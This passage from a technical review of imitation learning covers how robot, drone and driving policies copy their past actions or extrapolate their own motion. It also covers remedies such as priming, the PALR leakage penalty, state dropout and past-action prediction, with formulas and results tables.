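Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with priming. When the first network received the full history, the success rate fell to 37.1 per cent, close to that of the plain history policy. When both networks received only the current image, the rate fell to 13.8 per cent. Removing the stop-gradient lowered it to 44.4 per cent, mainly because of more timeouts.

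Training the first network to completion before starting the main one gave 47.3 per cent, with fewer timeouts but more collisions. Wen and colleagues suspect that the main network then relied too much on the first network's guess. In normal training, the guess had most influence when the car was setting off, and less once it was moving and the history could refine the action.

Both methods give one network only the current image and stop the policy's loss from changing the network that supplies the extra input. The experiments support this design more clearly than they support the residual target or the theory about simple functions.

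### Measuring what leaks from the past

Seo and colleagues turned their measure of copying into a training penalty. They call it leakage when the imitator's action still depends on the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known. There is no leakage when the imitator's action âₜ satisfies

âₜ ⊥ aₜ₋₁ | aₜ

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". The target-conditioned adversary from 2020 had the same aim. Seo and colleagues replaced the adversary with a formula, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), and call the resulting method Past Action Leakage Regularization, or PALR.

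The formula uses kernels. A kernel scores how similar two values are, and the Gaussian kernel that Seo and colleagues used gives 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. Averaging a kernel over a set of data gives a function μ that is high where values are common, much like a smoothed histogram. Let φₜ be the policy's internal representation of the history. For each current action, the criterion compares how φₜ and the previous action occur together with how they would occur if they were unrelated:

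HSCIC(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) = ‖μ(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) − μ(φₜ | aₜ) ⊗ μ(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ)‖²

Here ⊗ denotes the product of the two separate functions, and ‖·‖² is a squared distance. With a suitable kernel, the average over all current actions is zero only if there is no leakage.

When actions vary continuously, hardly any two steps share exactly the same current action, so the estimate has to borrow from steps with similar ones. For a batch of n examples, let K_φ, K₋ and K be tables of the similarities between every pair of representations, previous actions and current actions. The weights wᵢ = (K + nλI)⁻¹kᵢ, where kᵢ is column i of K, pick out examples whose current action resembles that of example i. The estimate is the average over i of

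wᵢᵀ(K_φ ⊙ K₋)wᵢ − 2wᵢᵀ(K_φwᵢ ⊙ K₋wᵢ) + (wᵢᵀK_φwᵢ)(wᵢᵀK₋wᵢ)

Here λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation, I is the identity matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The three terms come from expanding the squared distance above.

A computer can evaluate this expression on each batch and calculate directly how to change the representation to reduce it. No second network has to learn to find the leak, so training does not alternate between two opponents, and leakage cannot go unnoticed because an adversary was badly trained. The policy minimises

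−log π(aₜ | φₜ) + α HSCIC(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Seo and colleagues prove that if the representation has no leakage, the action chosen from it has none either. Penalising the action directly worked less well in most of their tests. In Walker2d with two observations, for example, it scored 58.5, compared with 79.8 for penalising the representation.

### The penalty at the traffic light

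The traffic-light recording shows how strong the penalty has to be. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. At the 60 braking steps, the previous action is always "brake", so the leakage is zero. At the 40 throttle steps, the previous action is "brake" once and "throttle" 39 times. A representation that stores the previous action has a leakage of 4 × (1/40 × 39/40)², or 0.0024, at these steps. The average over the whole recording is 0.00095.

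A representation that stores the light's colour with two mistakes has almost no leakage. Its prediction error is 0.02 and the copycat's is 0.01, so the penalty outweighs the difference only if α exceeds about 10.5. Seo and colleagues used a different loss and kernel, and chose an α of 10 or 100 for the robots and 1,000 for driving.

The penalty is weakest in recordings where the action rarely changes, which are also the recordings where copying is most accurate. For example, halving the share of throttle steps that follow a braking step cuts the leakage at those steps to about a quarter.

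### Six methods on the same recordings

Seo and colleagues tested PALR and the other methods in the same experiments in which they re-examined the adversary. They trained each robot policy on 30,000 examples from D4RL, a public collection of recordings, and also included a lane-following task in CARLA. In the table, a score of 100 again means the policy matched the expert.

| Task, observations | History | Keyframe weights | Priming | Residual prediction | Adversary | PALR |
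|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| Hopper, 4 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d, 4 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 25.4 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 74.1 | 64.3 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 59.0 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Ant, 2 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 51.7 | 44.1 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
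| Ant, 4 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| Lane following, 3 | 52.5 | 66.6 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

PALR had the highest average in every row, although its advantage in Ant was small or absent. Residual prediction, the best method in dense traffic, did worse than the plain history policy throughout. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it does not penalise dependence between the imitator's actions and the expert's. But priming and keyframe weights don't either, and they usually did better. Another reason may be that a walking gait is regular, so past actions can predict its changes.

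The comparison favours PALR somewhat. Seo and colleagues tried five penalty strengths in each robot task and four in the lane-following task, and kept the one with the highest score in the simulator. They also tuned the adversary this way and, in the robot tasks, the keyframe weights, but not priming or residual prediction. The lane-following policies also received fixed features from a pretrained image network, while the original driving versions of priming and residual prediction trained their image networks on the task.

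Seo and colleagues meant to withhold velocities from their HalfCheetah policies, but the documentation they followed did not match the simulator. According to the simulator's file, the policies received five velocities and lacked four joint angles.

PALR also failed on a second driving task, in which the car had to navigate a town and no method did meaningfully better than acting at random. Seo and colleagues say the likely cause is that the same observation appeared with different expert actions in about 60 per cent of the training examples.

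They also tested a plain information bottleneck. In Walker2d with two observations, the best score with the bottleneck was 44.3, compared with 53.0 without it, although a bottleneck had clearly helped in the same task in 2020.

### Whether less leakage explains the scores

PALR lowered the measured leakage in all eight robot settings, but only by 0.1 to 2.9 per cent. The reductions were smallest in Ant, where scores hardly improved, which is consistent with leakage being the problem. The size of these reductions is hard to judge without knowing what value a perfect imitator would get. An estimate that pools similar but unequal actions need not reach zero even for such an imitator.

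A second measure of leakage, based on mutual information, agrees less well with the scores. In Walker2d with two observations, where PALR raised the score most, this measure rose slightly, from 0.2685 to 0.2705. With four observations, residual prediction had the lowest value of any method, 0.2353, but scored only 25.4. A policy can therefore leak little information about past actions and still perform poorly, perhaps because it has also lost information it needs.

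### A drone that copies its last command

In *Aero-VPA*, Yeonseok Lee's study of drones in simulated forests, copying the last recorded velocity command typically came within 0.02 metres a second of the expert's next one, about as close as the trained policy's predictions. When Lee replaced the last command with one from another moment, the policy's output moved to within 0.31 metres a second of the expert's action at that other moment, whereas the expert's actions at the two moments typically differed by 1.13 metres a second.

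Hiding the last command only moved the copying to the measured velocity, which follows the commands after a short delay.

Lee tested four remedies on policies that had already been through DAgger. In the third round of training, one policy did not receive the last command, and another received neither the command nor the measured velocity. For a third, Lee replaced both with their average values in half of the training frames. The fourth used keyframe weights, with a weight for each frame of

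min(1 + ‖aₜ − āₜ‖ / 0.1, 10)

where aₜ is the expert's next command and āₜ the last one sent. A typical difference of 0.02 metres a second gives a weight of 1.2, and a difference of 0.9 or more gives the maximum of 10.

None of the remedies stopped the copying. The four policies completed between 11.1 and 15.6 per cent of 180 missions, compared with 21.1 per cent for the first round of DAgger and 12.8 per cent for the second.

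This is limited evidence against the remedies. Lee trained each version only once and did not train a third-round policy without a remedy, so the separate effect of each remedy is unknown. The last command was also not fully withheld. The part of the system that predicts how the camera's view is about to change always received it. That prediction then went to the part that chooses the action, which could have recovered some of the command from it.

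Copying was probably not the policies' only fault. In 26 to 36 per cent of decisions, they steered the drone in a direction that was outside the camera's view or had no valid depth reading. Lee added a safety program that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and adjusts any command that would bring the drone too close to one. This raised the first-round policy's success rate from 21.1 to 52.2 per cent and cut crashes from 72.2 to 22.2 per cent, although timeouts rose from 2.8 to 23.3 per cent.

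The policy can still copy its last command, but when the safety program corrects a command, it gives the policy the corrected version as the last command. When the drone has stalled or backed away from an obstacle, the program also moves it towards the next waypoint for a second, so that the policy does not keep copying a command to stand still.

### When a policy needs its past actions

Suppose a robot has to wipe a table twice and then put down the cloth. If the table looks the same after each wipe, a policy without information about its past actions cannot do the task, because the correct next action depends on how many times the robot has already wiped.

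Residual prediction can handle this case in principle. Switching from wiping to putting down the cloth is a change of action, so learning to predict it can train the memory stream to detect that two wipes have taken place, if both fall within its history. For driving, Chuang and colleagues also trained the memory stream to predict the car's speed, which partly reflects recent throttle and braking. The memory therefore keeps some information about past actions that a single image cannot supply.

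Priming leaves the whole history available to the main network, so it can count the wipes even though the first network cannot. However, the main network can also still copy past actions, as it apparently did in the 27.9 per cent of cases where a frozen history made the car stop.

PALR allows the encoder, which turns the history into the representation, to use past actions as long as the representation contains no more information about them than the correct current action implies. A representation that contains only "wipe" or "put down the cloth" meets this condition, even if the encoder had to count wipes to produce it.

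PALR is less satisfactory when the right action is uncertain. In the earlier example of a light that the imitator sometimes misreads, the imitator predicted most accurately by combining the light with the previous action. PALR penalises that combination, which makes the policy respond more strongly to a green light but also to a red light it mistakes for green. In Walker2d, Seo and colleagues found that leakage kept falling as they strengthened the penalty, but the score peaked at an intermediate strength. They could not find that strength from recordings alone. They also assume that the history contains everything the expert's action depends on, which they acknowledge may be false outside simulation.

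For Lee's drone, the last command is useful information as well as a shortcut. The simulated drone takes 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command, and the policy makes about 30 decisions a second, so roughly seven decisions pass before the first has any effect. The measured velocity does not yet reflect those commands. Without them as input, the policy may correct the same error several times, but including them lets the policy copy them. Some later robot policies take the opposite approach to removal and learn to predict past actions as well as future ones.

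## Driving planners that extrapolate their own motion, 2023–2026

A driving planner is a policy that outputs a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller then follows. Many planners receive their car's speed, acceleration and past path, which driving papers call its ego status. These inputs reveal the driver's recent actions almost as clearly as the input to the drone in *Aero-VPA*, which received its last command and learned to copy it.

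### Predicting a path without looking at the road

A car that drives straight at speed v with a constant acceleration a travels this distance in t seconds:

vt + ½at²

Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres a second has just begun to brake for a red light, slowing by 2 metres a second every second. The formula puts the car 21 metres ahead after three seconds. This is about right, even though the formula takes no input about the light, because the car's deceleration already reflects the driver's response to it.

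When the planner drives, no expert has already started braking for it. At a steady 10 metres a second, the formula gives 30 metres whether the light is red or green. The car follows that path at the same speed, so the next prediction is the same. The planner is a copycat policy that outputs a path instead of a pedal position. It runs the red light because it continues its past motion, just as a network that extrapolates ChauffeurNet's trail of dots runs a stop sign.

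### A planner with no cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner could score this way. nuScenes is a public collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers usually scored planners on it in open loop, measuring the average distance between the planned path and the driver's actual path over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path overlapped another road user.

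Zhai and colleagues built a small network, AD-MLP, that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. AD-MLP's planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the driver's. VAD-Base, a camera-based planner that also received the car's motion, averaged 0.37 metres. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14 per cent against 0.19, but that difference amounts to only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

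With the past path alone, the network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The command contains information about the driver's future path, because the usual rule sets it to "left" if the driver moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. Camera-based planners receive this command too.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test without the past path, objecting that a human driver, not the planner, had produced it. They kept the recorded speed and acceleration, although these also came from the human driver. They scored their version, Ego-MLP, and several other planners with the same code. The last column shows their new measure, which is how often a planned path hits the edge of the road.

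| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Distance from driver's path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge hit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD-Base | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

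Adding the car's motion as an input cut both camera-based planners' distance from the driver's path by more than half. Without it, neither planner came close to Ego-MLP. Driving straight on at the current speed did much worse than Ego-MLP, which could also use the car's acceleration and turning, and the command.

### Straight roads and average scores

Li and colleagues found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, and that turning scenes make up only 13 per cent of the data used for evaluation. An extra metre of error in every turning scene would therefore raise the average error no more than an extra 15 centimetres in every other scene would.

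One of their experiments shows how this can mislead. They built a simple camera-based planner that received no information about its own motion, then trained a second version that also had to map the road. Mapping cut the collision rate in turns from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent but raised it on straight stretches from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent. The overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, which hid the improvement in turns.

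The changepoint inequality describes the same effect in training, where the few paths that depart from the current motion barely affect the total error. Those departures include stops and starts as well as turns. The 73.9 per cent counted as driving straight therefore includes some of them, such as braking for a red light on a straight road. Braking takes only a moment to begin, and the car's deceleration then predicts much of the rest of the stop.

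### What a blind baseline does not prove

A planner without cameras can score well on the test, but that does not prove that a particular camera-based planner ignores its cameras, because two planners can reach the same score in different ways. When UniAD was given the car's motion, it hit the road edge about half as often as Ego-MLP, which suggests that it was getting useful information from its images. Zhai and colleagues called their own network an "impractical toy" and expected camera-based planning to be much safer.

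Li and colleagues tested whether the version of VAD-Base that receives the car's motion also uses its cameras, by replacing every image with a blank one. The planner could no longer detect anything, yet its distance from the driver's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and road-edge hits from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. The images therefore had some influence, but surprisingly little for a planner that is supposed to depend on them.

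They also gave the planner false speeds. Halving the speed increased the distance to 3.19 metres. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a good planner should also plan a shorter path when given a lower speed. Both tests used the same mostly straight recordings, and the planner did not drive the car in either.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores with the car's own motion

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested its planners by having them drive in simulation. It used nuPlan, which includes 1,300 hours of driving in four cities and a simulator. The planners received a map and the positions of other road users instead of images, so perception errors could not explain a failure.

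The planner drove for 15 seconds in each closed-loop test. The other vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or followed a simple rule for reacting to the planner's car. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine measures such as obeying traffic rules and making progress. The table gives results for 280 scenarios of 14 types.

| Information about the car's own motion | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
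|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| None, only current position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| Speed, acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| Speed, acceleration, steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 |
| Speed, acceleration, steering angle, with state dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

The planner given past motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Excluding the version with state dropout, the planner given only its position and heading had the worst open-loop score and the best closed-loop scores. Since these planners measure all positions relative to the car, position and heading reveal almost nothing about how it is moving. The planner has to choose a suitable speed from the surroundings, so its prediction of how far the car will travel often differs from what the driver did.

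Withholding speed and acceleration from the planner helped only when its training also included random shifts to the car's recorded position and motion. Cheng and colleagues recalculated all coordinates from the shifted position and kept the driver's path as the target, so that the planner learned to return to it. Without the shifts, a planner given only its position and heading scored 71.9 in replayed traffic, while one also given speed and acceleration scored 80.7. With the shifts, the first scored 86.0 and the second 81.8. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second planner gained so little because it was still extrapolating its own motion.

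### The state-dropout encoder

State dropout is meant to make the planner less likely to use speed as a shortcut while keeping it as an input. The encoder turns each measurement, such as speed or steering angle, into its own list of numbers. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each list, then combines them. During training, the encoder randomly drops each measurement except position and heading, with a probability of 0.75 in the final planner. The planner must therefore often work out the path from the road and traffic, but it can use the measurements when they are present.

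This method resembles ChauffeurNet's past-motion dropout, except that it drops each current measurement separately. Higher dropout rates improved closed-loop performance. In replayed traffic, the planner scored 81.7 with a rate of 0.25, 83.7 with 0.5 and 86.5 with 0.75. The highest rate slightly lowered the open-loop score, so choosing the rate by that score would have selected a planner that performed worse in closed loop.

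*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) describes a generative planner that also did better without its speed, acceleration and turning rate, scoring 89.2 on nuPlan without them and 78.7 with them. State dropout raised the lower score to 82.9, recovering about 40 per cent of the loss. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, dropout had scored half a point higher than withholding the measurements, a difference small enough to be chance.

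### Training the planner while it drives

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, show that the harm depends on how the planner learns. Their planner practises in a simulator where the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. At each step, it receives a reward for staying close to where the expert was at that moment and matching the expert's speed:

r = α exp(−β δ/κ) + (1 − α) exp(−γ |v − v*|)

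Here δ is the distance between the planner's car and the expert's, κ is how far the expert moved in the last step, and v and v* are the two cars' speeds. The constants α, β and γ set the balance, and a small number added to κ prevents division by zero when the expert is stationary. An episode ends with a penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the expert.

If a car stays stopped at a green light, it falls further behind the expert and its reward shrinks at every step, so copying its previous action is no longer penalized only once. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't need an expert to label new situations.

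With the same network, behavioural cloning scored 53.6 in replayed traffic and 32.4 in reactive traffic, while this method scored 90.4 and 86.5. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because practice also teaches a planner to recover from other mistakes. Information about the car's own motion improved this planner but harmed planners trained only on recordings, which is more specific evidence of copying.

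Giving a planner the car's own state as input does not always harm its driving, even when it is trained on recordings. *DiffE2E* (2025) reports that removing this input lowered a camera-based planner's closed-loop driving score in CARLA.

### Newer tests of blind planners

Later benchmarks were designed to reward extrapolation less. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by continuing at constant velocity. The planner commits to a path for four seconds, and a short simulation scores that path for safety, progress and comfort. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives 220 routes in closed loop in the CARLA simulator.

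In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested both benchmarks by removing the camera images from the planner DrivoR. In one version, they replaced the images with stored information from earlier drives through the same place. This information can include the road layout or a pedestrian crossing, but not the current traffic or the colour of a traffic light.

| DrivoR's inputs | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
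|---|---|---|
| Cameras and the car's own motion | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories and the car's own motion | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Only the car's own motion | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner's score fell by less than three points when it could not see the current scene. Löwens and colleagues found that in most cases where it stopped correctly at a red light or crossing, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to continue the human driver's braking. Bench2Drive routes begin from a standstill, so a planner cannot infer what to do from the car's initial motion. AD-MLP, the blind planner that did well on nuScenes, completed none of these routes.

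Another test ran both planners in open and closed loop on the same 14 NAVSIM scenes. In open loop, the planner with memories scored 87.1 and the one with cameras scored 86.6. In closed loop, where the planner's own driving soon replaces the human driver's motion, the planner with memories scored 72.3 and the one with cameras scored 88.2. The closed-loop difference is large, although the sample is small.

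Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept each car's recorded past the same but gave it several different destinations. An imitation planner reached 51.0 per cent of the original destinations but only 20.6 per cent of the larger set. The lower figure is not clear evidence of copying, because the planner did not receive the destination as an input. When Zhou and colleagues chose whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the destination, it reached 30.8 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input, raised the figure to 49.6 per cent. But collisions rose from 15.6 to 22.3 per cent, and the share of cars leaving the road rose from 8.9 to 26.8 per cent.

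### Large driving models in 2026

The failure persists in larger models. *DriveMA* (2026) shows three scenes in which a stationary car faces a green light. An earlier planner, RAP, tends to stay almost where it is, while DriveMA moves off in all three. DriveMA receives four seconds of past positions, speeds and accelerations, but it has to choose a general action, such as "accelerate", before planning a path to match. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often either planner gets stuck.

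Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran a more systematic test on Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. They reconstructed real drives in a simulator and either let the car ahead continue as recorded or made it stop. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 metres a second but still hit the car in 13 of them, compared with none when the car ahead continued as recorded.

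In separate simulated scenes, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was in the lane, so the model had not simply failed to detect the stopped car. The model could also produce a safe path. When Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the car's exact position and guided its output towards stopping in time, without retraining it, all 13 collisions disappeared.

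They attribute the failure to the model's reliance on its past motion. Removing that input changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. As with VAD-Base, much of this reliance could be legitimate, since a car's speed largely determines how far it can travel in the next few seconds. The braking test is better evidence of a fault, but it does not establish that past motion caused the fault. VaVAM, a planner that receives video but no separate measurements of its own motion, collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes.

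*CausalDriveBench* (2026) also finds that Alpamayo-1.5's path depends mainly on its images and past motion. Replacing its written reasoning with contradictory instructions, such as emergency braking or rapid acceleration, barely changed the path.

The braking failure would rarely show up in recorded driving, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a few such frames in nuScenes.

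### Remedies in current use

No remedy has become standard for all planners. According to Canevaro and colleagues, most imitation planners on nuPlan now leave the car's speed and acceleration out of their inputs. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes single-frame input as still preferred in leading imitation methods. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other approaches, including past-motion dropout, priming and closed-loop reinforcement learning. Yet DrivoR, DriveMA and Alpamayo-1.5 still receive information about their own motion.

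Another option is to process the scene and the car's motion in separate branches before combining them. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) does this and reports less reliance on the car's motion, but it evaluates the planner in open loop on nuScenes. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores only as supporting evidence. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) notes that developers still evaluate camera-based planners mainly by their open-loop error and collision rate on nuScenes.

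A planner may still get information about the car's speed when speed is left out of its inputs. Many camera-based planners convert their images into a top-down map and shift the maps from earlier frames to line up with the present one. The size of the shift depends on how far the car has moved, so the aligned maps can reveal its speed. Li and colleagues found that UniAD's official version used the car's motion in this part of the network. Without that motion data, the average distance between the planned path and the driver's path rose from 0.66 to 1.03 metres.

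## Long histories in policies that predict action sequences, 2023–2026

Driving planners output a path for the next few seconds. Many recent robot-arm policies similarly predict a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and carry out some or all of it before predicting again. Repeating the last action is often a poor way to predict a whole chunk, so researchers have asked again whether policies can use long histories. A robot needs a long history if, for example, it has to remember which drawers it has already searched.

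### Action chunks

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT, a method that predicts actions in chunks, for a two-armed robot that does delicate jobs such as fitting a battery into a remote control. An operator demonstrates each task at 50 actions a second, so a task of 8 to 14 seconds takes 400 to 700 steps. If a policy chooses one action at a time, each small error can take the arm further from the demonstrated path. A policy that chooses k actions at a time makes only one decision every k steps.

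ACT receives the current camera images and joint positions and predicts the next k target positions for both arms. Its average success rate over two simulated tasks, each with scripted and human demonstrations, rose from 1 per cent at k = 1 to 44 per cent at k = 100, which covers two seconds. The rate fell slightly at k = 200 and k = 400, when the robot could hardly react to new observations.

ACT received no past observations, so a reduced tendency to copy from history cannot explain this gain. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues attribute it to fewer accumulating errors and better handling of pauses. A chunk can contain a whole pause and the movement after it, so the policy doesn't need a history to track how long the pause has lasted.

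Recording fewer actions per second would also make repeating the previous action a less accurate way to predict the next one, but it makes the robot harder to operate. When six people controlled the robot at 5 actions a second instead of 50, they took 62 per cent longer to thread a cable tie and separate two cups.

### When chunks make repetition less accurate

In the earlier example, a driver switches pedals every 20 seconds, or every 200 steps at ten actions a second. A copycat that repeats the last action has an error of 0.5 per cent. If it predicts a chunk of k actions by repeating the last action k times, its j-th prediction is wrong j times in 200, so its average error is (k + 1)/400. An imitator that predicts each switch but gets the timing slightly wrong has an error of 2 per cent for any chunk length.

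| Actions in chunk | Copycat's error | Error of imitator that foresees changes | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | copycat |
| 7 | 2% | 2% | equal |
| 50 | 12.75% | 2% | imitator |

Predicting chunks of actions discourages copying only if the observations show that a change is coming. A camera can show that a robot's gripper is about to reach a cup, but not that a red light will turn green in three seconds. If changes come without warning, even an imitator that always reads the present situation correctly gets 12.25 per cent of a 50-action chunk wrong. The copycat's error rate is only half a percentage point higher, the same difference as with single actions. Chunks also do little to discourage a copycat that extrapolates a regular motion, because it can continue the pattern through the whole chunk.

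A policy that executes a whole chunk of actions before predicting again has fewer chances to copy its past actions. At 10 actions per second, a policy that executes 50 at a time predicts from its history 4 times in 20 seconds instead of 200, but a wrong decision then lasts five seconds.

### Diffusion policies and short histories

Many policies that predict chunks are diffusion policies. To train one, Chi and colleagues add random noise ε to a recorded chunk Aₜ and have a network predict that noise from the noisy chunk, the observations and the noise level n. The loss is

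‖ε − ε_θ(oₜ, Aₜ + ε, n)‖²

where ε_θ is the network. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, until a usable chunk remains. Different starting noise can lead to different chunks. If some demonstrators push a block from the left and others from the right, the policy can choose one side, whereas a policy trained on squared error tends towards an average of the two.

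Chi and colleagues usually gave the policy two observations and had it predict 16 actions and execute 8 of them. A longer observation history made little difference when the observations were exact measurements of the scene. With camera images, it lowered performance, especially for the version built on a convolutional network. Chi and colleagues found two observations a good choice for most tasks.

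### Policies that are less predictable than the expert

Torne and colleagues tested whether copying was to blame by measuring the predictability ratio, which is above 1 when an imitator's actions are easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's are. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared diffusion policies with regression policies, which learn a single best guess for each action. Regression policies with long histories had ratios above 1, while diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

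Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of the past, the opposite fault to copying. But noisy actions can also produce a low ratio. Suppose an expert moves so smoothly that predicting each action by repeating the last one gives a mean squared error of 0.001. An imitator makes the same movement but adds independent noise with a variance of 0.005 to every action. The difference between two consecutive actions then includes the noise in both, so the error rises to 0.001 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.011, and the ratio of the expert's error to the imitator's is about 0.09. Apart from the added noise, this imitator follows the past as closely as the expert does.

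Task failure could also lower the ratio. The diffusion policies with a history completed 17 per cent of trials in one of these tasks and none in the other two, and a robot that keeps missing its target may move erratically for many reasons. Jumps between consecutive action chunks would also make the robot's actions harder to predict.

Underuse of the past cannot be the whole explanation. A policy that made no use of its history should do about as well as one that never received it. In a task that involves hanging up a tool, however, the diffusion policy without a long history succeeded in 51 per cent of trials, while the one with a long history never succeeded. The history must therefore have harmed training or performance. Torne and colleagues also gave diffusion policies their previous 16 actions as an input, which did not help.

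### Predicting past actions

Their remedy, Past-Token Prediction, asks the policy to reconstruct its past actions along with predicting future ones:

(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ)

Here k is the length of the history and h is how far ahead the policy predicts. To reconstruct the old actions, the network must extract information from the old observations. Training therefore rewards the policy for keeping much of the information that the 2020 adversary was meant to remove.

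Processing every past image during training takes a lot of memory, so Torne and colleagues split the training into stages:

1. Train an image encoder as part of a policy with a short history.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its output for every recorded image.
3. Train the rest of the policy on long sequences of these stored outputs, with past and future actions as targets.

The robot can also use the reconstruction to check its predictions. The policy generates several candidate sequences, and the robot compares the past part of each with the actions it took. It then executes the future part of the closest match. With five candidates instead of one, the success rate rose by about five percentage points on three difficult tasks.

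The table shows success rates in per cent. "Past" means that the policy also learned to predict past actions. The policies without a history received at most one earlier frame.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past | Regression, no history | Regression, history | Regression, history and past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
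| Fit a square onto a peg | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Hang up a tool | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport an object | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Return a block to its start | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
| Long version of the peg task | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |

Adding a history cut the average success of diffusion policies from 50 to 17 per cent, and predicting past actions raised it to 81 per cent. Regression policies improved from 31 to 65 per cent with a history alone, and predicting past actions added only three percentage points. A history helped the regression policies in five of the six tasks, even though their ratios suggested copying. As with the robots in the 2020 experiments, the information in a history can improve performance more than copying harms it.

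Torne and colleagues also tested policies on four real-robot tasks, including moving exactly two scoops of material and replacing a used roll of tape with a new one. Success averaged 70 per cent for policies with past-action prediction and 15 per cent for policies without a history. Policies with a history but without past-action prediction almost never succeeded in three of the four tasks. They had trouble grasping and placing objects, while the policies without a history often miscounted scoops or replaced the wrong object.

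Training on past actions also made policies depend less on executing long chunks. When the robot carried out only one action at a time, success on the long peg task rose from 2 per cent with 2 observations to 81 per cent with 16.

### A retest with other networks and more data

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies to find out when long histories fail. They varied the task, the number of demonstrations, the history length and the network. The diffusion transformer that Torne and colleagues had used, with changes meant to improve it, often failed as the history grew. A convolutional network that used attention to select information from each past time step did much better, especially with few demonstrations.

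The amount of data mattered too. In one of their tasks, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away and then pushes it back to where it started. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones, although the task requires memory. With 48 or 96, they did better. When the robot could grasp the object instead of pushing it, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results.

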